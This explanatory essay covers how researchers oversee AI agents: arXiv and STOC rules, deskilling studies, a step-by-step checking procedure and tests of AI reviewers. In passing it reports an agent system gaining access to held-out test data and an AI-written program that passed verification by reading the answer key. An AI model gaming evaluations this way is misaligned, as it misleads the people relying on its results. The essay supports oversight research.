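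Topaz's rule seems better for readers than automatic retraction, because retracting a sound study over one stray citation would remove good evidence from the literature. The rule also requires someone to judge each paper.

### What arXiv's rules test

Under arXiv's code of conduct, everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, whether or not AI generated them. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty in a post that FlowingData (2026) quotes. According to Research Information, arXiv bans authors for a year if their submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After that, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will.

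Such evidence includes hallucinated references and chatbot comments left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary or, in an example from CERN Courier (2026), an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Using AI to draft, edit or analyse does not trigger the ban, according to The Next Web.

The ban applies when the finished text contains an obvious trace of unchecked output, so a paper with a faulty regression and a clean reference list would escape it. Authors can also avoid the penalty by running software that confirms each reference exists, without reading any of the works. If they did, reference lists would improve, but the number of fabricated references would become a less reliable measure of how much work goes unchecked.

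Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that policing it at scale may be impossible. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv gained 3,353 hallucinated references in August 2025 alone.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The server received 40,363 submissions in September, almost double the number two years earlier, and these led to nearly 9,000 support tickets. arXiv said in its announcement that AI makes it easy to produce "thin papers of narrow scope" and to divide one study into several papers (Gault, 2026).

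This limit rations volunteer moderators' time, regardless of whether anyone has checked the work. Someone can submit two unchecked papers every month, while a careful researcher with three finished papers must wait to submit the third. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

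### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying a more direct test. Its *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as authors using AI to solve important open questions without understanding the questions or why anyone studies them. Their proofs may be correct, for example when a computer has verified the theorem, but the authors could not answer basic questions after a talk.

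For its 2027 meeting, STOC allows each author at most five submissions. Authors must put their names on submissions, which used to be anonymous, and the organisers post every submission publicly. The committee wants authors to take responsibility for their work and to submit finished papers instead of rushed drafts. Public posting also lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.

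Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one visible author explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the presentation. Reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

The rules differ in what they can detect:

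| Rule | What it tests | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's one-year ban | Whether the text contains obvious unchecked output | A wrong analysis with real references |
| arXiv's monthly limit | How often a person submits | Two unchecked papers a month |
| STOC's limit of five | How many submissions list the same author | Five unchecked papers |
| STOC's public names and papers | Whether authors will attach their names to the work before acceptance | Errors that the authors do not know about |
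| STOC's video | Whether an author can explain the work | A mistake that the author also believes |

The video comes closest to testing for augmentation, because a researcher who can explain why a proof works can at least partly defend it. It is a weaker test than an oral examination, because nobody can ask follow-up questions and an author could rehearse an AI-written explanation. Reviewers also do not have to watch it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, their videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members.

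Pennock holds that scientists who use agents have three duties: to oversee the work, disclose it and answer for it. These duties are a useful standard for judging the rules. Both arXiv and STOC require disclosure. STOC requires it for substantive AI use but exempts minor copy-editing of the authors' own text. Disclosure helps readers decide where to look for errors, but it relies on honesty and does not show that anyone checked the output. STOC's named authors and videos make it easier to hold people to account. None of the rules lets an outsider see how the authors oversaw the agents. The ban comes closest, but it punishes only lapses visible in the text.

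Pennock also rejects listing AI agents as authors or calling them "scientists". STOC requires all listed authors to be human. This ensures that readers have a person to question, though that person may not know the answer.

### Do the limits burden careful authors?

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's monthly limit ties the pace of published science to how much time volunteers have rather than how much science people do. Submissions that arXiv rejects also count towards the limit. Researchers with agents that run analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result in days. Avasthi considers this still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Avasthi discloses at the start of the post that Claude organised it from a list of grievances and ideas, and that Avasthi then argued with the draft and revised it.

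The objection is correct that a limit on the number of submissions cannot distinguish a fast, careful researcher from a careless one. But having no limit also harms careful authors. Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other people's work for days or weeks. A shorter queue helps a researcher who has one good paper. Someone with three can ask a co-author to submit the third or wait until the next month, though a researcher who works alone can only wait.

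For now, most careful authors probably gain more from the limit than they lose, if Dietterich is right that the heavy submitters are few. That will change if AI speeds up careful research so much that many good researchers regularly finish three papers a month, because the limit would then delay a lot of sound work. The limit also does nothing about the correct but minor papers that Gans regretted finishing, unless someone produces them very quickly.

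STOC's video requirement is better targeted. An author who understands the proof would have to prepare a talk anyway if the paper were accepted, while an author who doesn't must learn it first. STOC also considers requests for exceptions. But arXiv could not easily adopt the same rule, because 25-minute videos for all its September 2026 submissions would have totaled almost 17,000 hours.

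## Does delegating research weaken the ability to check it?

A decision gate or a cross-check works only if someone can recognise a mistake. Most researchers learned to do this by running analyses and reading papers themselves, which is the work they now hand to agents. Delegation could therefore cause deskilling, the loss of a skill or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. The argument has four steps:

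1. Checking an AI system's work takes skill.
2. People acquire and keep that skill by doing the work.
3. Delegation reduces how much of the work they do.
4. So delegation gradually weakens their ability to check.

Zhang calls the result a verification gap, in which people who took no part in producing an output can't reliably verify it. For example, a researcher who has never sorted interview transcripts by theme would struggle to judge whether an AI system had found the right themes.

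In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) argue that automation and augmentation are interdependent in organisations, and warn that overemphasising either one starts a harmful, self-reinforcing cycle. Zhang takes from their work a cycle in which each act of delegation erodes the ability that augmentation needs. A researcher who judges an agent's regressions well today may do so because of years spent running regressions, and may judge them less well after five years without running any. Raisch and Krakowski recommend combining automation and augmentation rather than always preferring augmentation.

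### When checking takes less skill than producing

Zhang's claim is too strong if it means that people must have helped produce an output to be able to check it. Referees find errors in papers they did not write, and a collaborator noticed the flaw in Sutter's program. The claim is more plausible if it means that people must know how to do that kind of work. In the experiment with planted defects, programmers who rated their skill higher resolved more of the defects.

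Even this weaker version fails where checking is easy, such as when a computer can verify a proof or a reader can look up whether a reference exists. The argument therefore applies mainly to work that has no easy external check.

Losing skill also matters more when a missed error does more harm. In the earlier data-cleaning example, delegating took 0.9 hours on average instead of six. If the researcher became less skilled and the half-hour test caught only 50% of serious errors instead of 95%, the average would rise to 4.5 hours (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 40), which is still less than six. But if each missed error wasted 500 hours instead of 40, the same loss of skill would raise the average from 5.5 hours to 50.5.

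### Can experienced people lose a skill?

The best-known evidence that using AI can weaken skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the system was on or off. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

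Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The patients may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

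The examinations with AI are another reason for caution, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although that difference could be chance. A heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered both later rates. Or the doctors may have been searching less carefully both with and without AI, and the AI system made up for only part of the loss.

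Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. The Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable:

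| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived (Poland) or was removed (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept almost none of that gain once they stopped using it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

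The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive rather than less able. A researcher in the same position could recover by working unaided for a while, but would check poorly until then.

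The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss either. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish result. The phases also came in a fixed order over several years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, calls it a reassuring signal.

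*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal. That study also concerned a fast visual skill, finding growths on a screen, and nobody knows whether the judgement needed to assess a research design would fade at the same rate.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger, because some of it comes from randomised experiments. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

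The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (*p* = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

The largest gap was on questions about debugging, the skill most obviously useful for checking an AI system's code. This is probably because people without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them. They encountered a median of three errors, compared with one for people using AI.

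Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the chatbot:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
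| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The people who kept asking the chatbot to fix or check their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz. They were checking their code in a sense, but they relied on the chatbot for most of the reasoning. Typing out the chatbot's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so effort alone was not enough to improve them.

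The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterward, so it can't show what they would have learned over a year. It also had no group with a human helper, and a colleague who wrote all the code might have harmed learning just as much.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger experiments with simpler tasks. In the first, online participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants could reach three with GPT-5's help. This left more weak participants in the AI group and probably exaggerated the gap.

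A second experiment fixed the problem by testing everyone before the AI system was available. Among 585 participants, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant. People in the AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

Most of these adults already knew how to solve simple fractions, so the problem was not a failure to learn something new. They may have missed some practice, or lost the will to work through a problem after getting instant answers. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, and they lost access to the AI system without warning, which may have annoyed some of them into giving up. Testing them a week later would help show whether the decline lasted.

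Observational studies suggest that the effect depends on the user. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, a pattern in practice records that may indicate reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement, but not among those who had qualified for major contests that prohibit AI. The strongest programmers may use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice, or they may improve quickly whatever they do.

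According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help improves immediate performance, while later performance without it stays flat or falls. The paper does not claim that this is already eroding learning on a large scale. Records of output show how people use the skills they have, but are weak evidence of whether they are gaining new ones.

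### Can people use AI without losing the skill?

One reply to the argument is that people can ask for explanations instead of answers. The quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's table fit this idea, but the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

Liu and colleagues similarly found that people who mainly asked AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarifications. The two groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation, though their motivation could still have differed. People who never had AI solved 77%, so asking for hints may avoid the harm without adding any learning.

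Better evidence comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarise. High-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, but a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. So the tool's design can matter, even when students don't choose how to use it.

Another reply is that some skills are no longer worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because people can easily correct syntax with an AI system or a web search. Zhang goes too far in suggesting that researchers must have calculated a variance inflation factor by hand to judge an AI system's use of one. This number measures how much the uncertainty of an estimate increases because explanatory variables overlap. A researcher can understand what a high value means and leave the arithmetic to software, as people already do with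 most statistics.

The reply works for skills that people don't need for checking research. It is harder to apply to debugging or judging a causal argument, because people still need those skills to supervise an agent. It is also partly a forecast, since those skills too will matter less if AI systems become more reliable than people at checking such work.

A third reply is that researchers can spend the time they save on judgement. Some of the scientists Ai2 interviewed hoped for something like this, although others worried about learning less. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gives this reply only mixed support. The survey collected 936 usable examples of real tasks from 319 people who used AI at work. Respondents said their effort had moved from gathering information to verifying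 it, and from doing tasks to overseeing them.

However, they reported that evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where they rated it, and more effort in only about 16%. AI may have helped them evaluate, or they may have evaluated less.

Respondents reported some critical thinking in 59% of the examples. The odds that they did so roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI system, on a five-point scale, and rose by about 30% with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task. The result for self-confidence fits the argument about skill, since people who feel able to do a task seem more willing to question the AI. But confidence is not the same as ability, and a one-time survey can't show that anyone's thinking has declined. In their comments, 58 of the 319 respondents said they had difficulty inspecting AI answers, for instance because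 they did not know the subject.

### What should research students still do by hand?

An experienced researcher who delegates too much may lose some skill at checking research, but a student who does so may never learn to check it at all. Zhang describes this as a crisis for doctoral training, which has traditionally taught students to run regressions, code interviews and write literature reviews, all of which agents can now do. Zhang wants students to keep learning these tasks, mainly so that they can evaluate work they will later delegate. For example, a student who has worked through a difference-in-differences analysis by hand can notice when an agent misapplies the test for parallel trends, an error that a student who has only learned to run the software package may miss.

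Zhang advises supervisors to identify the tasks that serve mainly as training and to protect them from automation until the student has mastered them. Together with the experiments, this suggests a rough division:

| Task | By hand at first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why an analysis fails | Yes | Fixing errors seems to teach people to recognise them |
| One complete example of each main method | Yes | The student has to know what its assumptions mean |
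| Sorting a sample of interviews by theme | Yes | The student needs their own reading to compare with the agent's |
| First draft of the main argument | Yes | The student can find gaps in their own reasoning before seeing the agent's version |
| Remembering the syntax of commands | No | Mistakes are usually easy to find and correct |
| Formatting tables and references | No | The student can check the result without having done the work |

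Only the first row has fairly direct experimental support, and that comes from programmers learning a software library in an hour. No study described here followed doctoral students through their training. The table doesn't show how much practice is enough. A supervisor could check whether a student has had enough by giving them an agent's analysis with a known error and seeing whether they can find and explain it.

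Academics disagree about how much research work people should keep doing by hand. Zhang contrasts Kustov, who argues that academia must adapt urgently to AI or lose its relevance, with Hosseini and colleagues, who warn of deskilling. Supervisors who accept the same evidence can still disagree if they expect different things from AI. One who thinks agents will soon check their own work reliably may see weeks of manual coding as wasted, while one who expects people to remain responsible for errors may see them as essential.

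Supervisors and students may also have different incentives. If a paper is due in a month, letting an agent run the analysis helps the supervisor immediately. The student may struggle years later, when they have to check an agent's work and nobody else there can tell whether it is right.

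## How can a researcher draw the line in a given project?

A researcher can draw the line before a project starts by writing down which decisions a person will make and which checks the work has to pass. Nobody has tested the whole procedure below in a trial. Some steps have experimental support, and the others are responses to ways delegated projects have gone wrong.

In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall released an empirical paper that Claude Code had produced in under an hour with very little oversight. It repeated and extended Hall's earlier study of universal vote-by-mail, in which every registered voter receives a ballot by mail. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Can AI vibe research replace social science*, Hall says he first gave Claude the old paper and its replication files and asked for a plan. Graham Straus then audited the result by hand, independently of Hall.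 Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, call the work remarkably good and its mistakes small, the kind a person might also make.

Hall knew the original study well, unlike most people who delegate an analysis. Suppose another researcher attempts a similar project. Counties adopted vote-by-mail in different years, and the agent has to add the most recent elections to an older dataset and estimate how vote-by-mail affected turnout. The details from here on are invented.

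### Before the agent starts

1. Write down the question in one sentence.
2. Write down the answer you expect, as a range.
3. Write down which results would count as failure.
4. List the choices that a person will make.

The researcher expects vote-by-mail to raise turnout by between 0 and 4 percentage points. If the agent reports a 12-point increase, the researcher has a reason to look for a mistake, whereas someone with no expectation might just find the result interesting. But people may check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, so the later checks have to be the same whatever the result.

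Two results would count as failure. The project stops if the agent can't reproduce the published estimate from the old data, and the paper makes no causal claim if turnout in the adopting counties was already rising faster than elsewhere. A researcher who has seen a striking estimate can easily find reasons why neither problem matters. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents make this temptation worse, because they quickly produce plausible analyses that a researcher can revise endlessly. Fa and Culjak don't accept a fluent explanation, or a significant result on a single dataset, as verification.

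The list of human choices includes how to define turnout, which looks like a technicality. Suppose a county has 150,000 adults who are eligible to vote:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 60,000 | 63,000 |
| Registered voters | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Turnout among registered voters | 60% | 57% |
| Turnout among eligible adults | 40% | 42% |

Turnout fell as a share of registered voters but rose by the other definition, because more people registered. An agent might well use registered voters as the denominator because the election files already contain that column. A researcher who had not listed the definition as a choice for a human to make could then publish a finding with the wrong sign, even though all the code was correct.

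### While the agent works

5. Ask for several options and choose between them on stated grounds.
6. Hold each decision gate before the results are visible.
7. Prepare the data and estimate the results with fixed code that a person has read.
8. Keep a log of instructions, versions, rejected options and every analysis run.

The researcher asks the assistant for three possible comparison groups and picks counties in the same state that adopted vote-by-mail later, because they vote in the same statewide races. Another researcher could dispute that reason, as the test for selecting requires.

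The researcher has to approve the design before seeing the estimates. Three comparison groups, two definitions of turnout and two time periods give 12 possible estimates. If vote-by-mail had no effect and the estimates were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹²). The true chance would be lower because the estimates share data, but still well above 5%. To keep the results hidden, the researcher can have the agent run everything with the adoption years shuffled among the counties. The researcher can then judge the design and table layout without knowing which choice gives the most impressive answer.

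The experiment on decision gates by Zhu and colleagues produced stronger evidence for fixed code than for the gates. Letting an agent repair its own code is not a substitute for fixed code. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that agents removed almost all loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of silent failures, in which it returns a wrong value.

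Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, a post from the World Bank, give three examples of silent errors. All three could occur in the turnout study:

- A many-to-many merge can match records wrongly when the identifier is not unique. Several American states have an Orange County, so merging on county names could give a Californian county Florida's turnout.
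- A command that forcibly drops duplicates keeps the first record it meets. If a state published its returns and later corrected them, the study might keep the uncorrected version.
- A comment may say that the standard errors allow for similarity within each county when the code does no such thing. The estimate would then look more precise than it is.

A few lines of fixed code can catch some of this. With 200 counties and six elections, the merged file should have 1,200 rows. If it has 1,212, the merge has matched something twice. The right number of rows doesn't prove the matches are right, so someone should also look at a few counties that share a name.

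Singh and colleagues turned their team's review checklists into instructions for an agent, with more than 60 checks. The agent first reads the code without running or changing anything and reports what it finds. It makes changes only after the researcher has chosen which problems to fix. In an easy test, it flagged all three errors in a small package that the team had built to contain them.

With the log, a researcher can return to an earlier step. *DiscoveryAgent*, by Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), describes a research system that saves every step. Its auditing agents found that the system had gained access to test data that should have stayed hidden until the final evaluation. The team identified the round where this happened, restored an earlier version and reran the affected work.

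An AI-assisted check needs a log too. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous post presenting an AI-agent audit of research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The post reported a number of problems but included no data or code, so readers could not check its findings.

### After the draft is finished

9. Rerun the whole analysis from the raw data.
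10. Open the cited sources.
11. Test a case with a known answer.
12. Explain the result without the draft or the AI system.

For the rerun, someone copies the raw files into an empty folder and runs the code from start to finish. This catches figures that came from a forgotten earlier version, but it repeats any mistake in the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) gives an example of a table that was reproduced exactly, although the code that generated the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals, of which 85% reproduced but 26 contained substantive coding errors. The researcher therefore has to compare the code with the methods section as well as the output with the tables.

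Software can confirm that cited works exist. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 034* of a newsletter on AI in science, describes PaperRaven, in which a language model proposes references and ordinary code rejects any it can't find in two databases. Someone still has to open the sources to check whether they support the claims.

The turnout study has two cases with a known answer. The researcher can make up data in which vote-by-mail raises turnout by exactly 2 points and see whether the code returns about 2. The agent can also reproduce the published estimate from the old elections. But neither test can expose a mistake in the data for the new elections, because the old study did not contain them. Uncritical delegation could happen most easily here, since a perfect replication makes the extension look checked too. To check the new data, the researcher can draw some of the rows at random and compare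 them with the official returns.

Removing one county at a time is also a useful check on whether the result depends on any single one. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to run this kind of test on 1,908 articles from top economics journals. In 963 of them, removing a single unit changed at least one reported estimate by more than 100%. This may be less serious than it sounds, because an article reports many estimates and one close to zero can easily double. But readers would need to know if it happened to the main estimate.

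Finally, the researcher tells a colleague why the later adopters are a fair comparison, what turnout means in the paper, and which finding would have stopped the project. If the researcher can't explain one of these choices, the agent probably made it alone.

### How many references or figures to check

Agents can produce work faster than people can review it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs within weeks. The people running the agents estimated that a full review would take months. In such cases the researcher has to check a sample, and a small sample is weaker evidence than people tend to think.

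If a share *p* of a long list is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean sample:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items checked, all sound | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
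| 100 | 3% |

A researcher who opens ten references and finds nothing wrong can't rule out that a quarter of the list is bad. For larger samples, the highest share of bad items that can't be ruled out is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked.

The formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. In a list of 40 references, a clean sample of ten is compatible with up to nine bad references among the other 30, and a clean sample of 30 is compatible with at most two among the other ten. One bad reference in a sample of ten raises the limit to about 39%, which is a good reason to check the rest.

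The sample has to be random, since references that the researcher already knows are more likely to be right. But it makes sense to open every source that the main argument depends on and sample only the others. The calculation covers only errors that the checker would recognise. Someone who reads only abstracts may pass a reference whose results section contradicts the claim.

### Estimating how many errors remain

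Sampling suits lists. It is less useful for an analysis in which a researcher has found nine errors and wants to know how many are left. Error seeding can give an estimate. A colleague plants known errors in a copy of the work, and someone who doesn't know where they are checks the copy. Then:

real errors ≈ real errors found × planted errors ÷ planted errors found

Suppose the colleague plants ten errors, and the check finds six of them along with nine real ones. The check seems to catch 60% of errors, so there are about 15 real errors (9 × 10 ÷ 6), about six of which are still undetected.

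The estimate is rough, because a check that finds six of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If the check also finds nine real errors, the total number of real errors could be anywhere from about 10 to 34.

The calculation also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the check catches 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, there are 30 real errors, and 21 remain undetected instead of six. People tend to plant obvious errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and the first set was too basic to be a useful test. To make the errors harder to find, Litvak had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

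Litvak suggests making the correction separately for each type of error. If a check catches only 10% of one type, the researcher would multiply the number found by ten. This doesn't work for a type of error that the check never catches, because the number found is always zero.

Seeding is therefore more reliable for testing the check than for counting errors. If a colleague plants three errors that the research group has made before and the check misses two, the researcher should change the check before relying on it. The colleague should keep a list of the planted errors, and everyone should delete the seeded copy afterwards.

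### Which aids have been tested?

The best trials of aids to checking come from medicine. The June 2026 trial of warning cues found a gain of 7.6 points. A larger effect appears in Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a trial published in July 2026. Its 96 physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2, and could revise their own answer if the two differed. The groups differed in what the physicians read about who was responsible:

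| Group (24 physicians each) | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No statement about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. This is a little discouraging for rules that make authors take responsibility for everything in a paper, although a statement in an online simulation is less of an incentive than a threat to someone's career. The fall in the equal-responsibility group could be due to chance.

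Much of the gain from the reminders probably came from physicians accepting good advice rather than catching the AI system's mistakes. The group that saw the reminders agreed with the AI system and revised its own answers more often than the group without a statement, and the groups' first diagnoses had been about equally accurate. Liu and Wu also warn that people may stop noticing such reminders over time.

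The reminder appeared only if the physician had already given a different answer, so when both made the same mistake, nothing prompted a second look. A researcher can similarly compare the agent's result with the expectation written down in step 2 and resolve any disagreement.

Every group in this trial diagnosed first, so it can't show whether deciding first helps. The imaging study *Who Goes First?* provides the support for deciding first. None of these trials involved a weeks-long research project.

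### Can a second AI system do the checking?

AI checkers have improved quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors the checkers found in papers that evaluate public policies. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, had found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99%. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error, and detection got worse when a paper had several. The models' confidence was also too unreliable for deciding when a person could skip the review.

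Litvak tested somewhat older models on errors chosen to be difficult, and the results were lower. The best system caught 71 of 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no new errors, so a researcher gains more from trying a different model than from rerunning the first.

However, different models also share blind spots. All 11 systems in Litvak's ranking missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing any given one would have been about 1 in 6,500. Each of the seven was an omission, such as the deletion of a paper's statement that it had reported all its measures and exclusions. Looking for things a paper should include but doesn't is still a good use of a person's time.

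The checks work better when the AI system can run code or look up sources as well as read the text. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, Claude found 79% of numerical errors from the text alone and 91% when it had the same instructions but could also run code. A system that had to retrieve the cited papers found 47% of citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training had already covered that literature. The choice of model mattered even more. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

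The largest test of agents checking one another is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint dated 19 November 2026. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of each submission. The referees objected to 11 of 16 drafts with a known flaw, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts had the flaw, a draft that drew the objection would have a 52% chance of having it (11 ÷ 21), so the objection was almost no evidence of the flaw.

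The results were better when an agent looked at the code. The journal's editor, also an agent, read the code behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a mismatch between code and claim in each. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers was looking them up in the answer key. Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The headline conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. A criticism from an AI referee can therefore be valuable, but someone has to test it before treating it as a finding.

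About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. They were also much worse at interpretation than at checking numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. A second agent with the same habit would have missed the error. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In a protein design competition, a separate reviewing agent helped one team but shared assumptions with the agents it reviewed.

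Queen and colleagues report that scientists working with their auditing agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The manual reviewers had only the paper and the code, so the detailed records available to the other group may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a person working with an AI checker can find far more errors than a person reading alone.

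A second AI system can do much of the checking if it comes from a different model family, has the data and code, and runs tests that could fail. A person still has to sort its objections. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught, and nobody has established how many of the other comments were right. The person should also interpret the numbers and judge what the paper leaves out.

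### Questions for a reviewer or supervisor

A reviewer usually sees only the finished paper, and a supervisor may see little more. A few questions can bring out how the work was done:

| Question | An answer that calls for a closer look |
|---|---|
| What result would have made you drop the main claim, and when did you write that down? | "We would have noticed if something was wrong." |
| Which alternative designs did you reject, and why? | The agent suggested only one. |
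| How many analyses did the agent run, and how many are in the paper? | Nobody kept count. |
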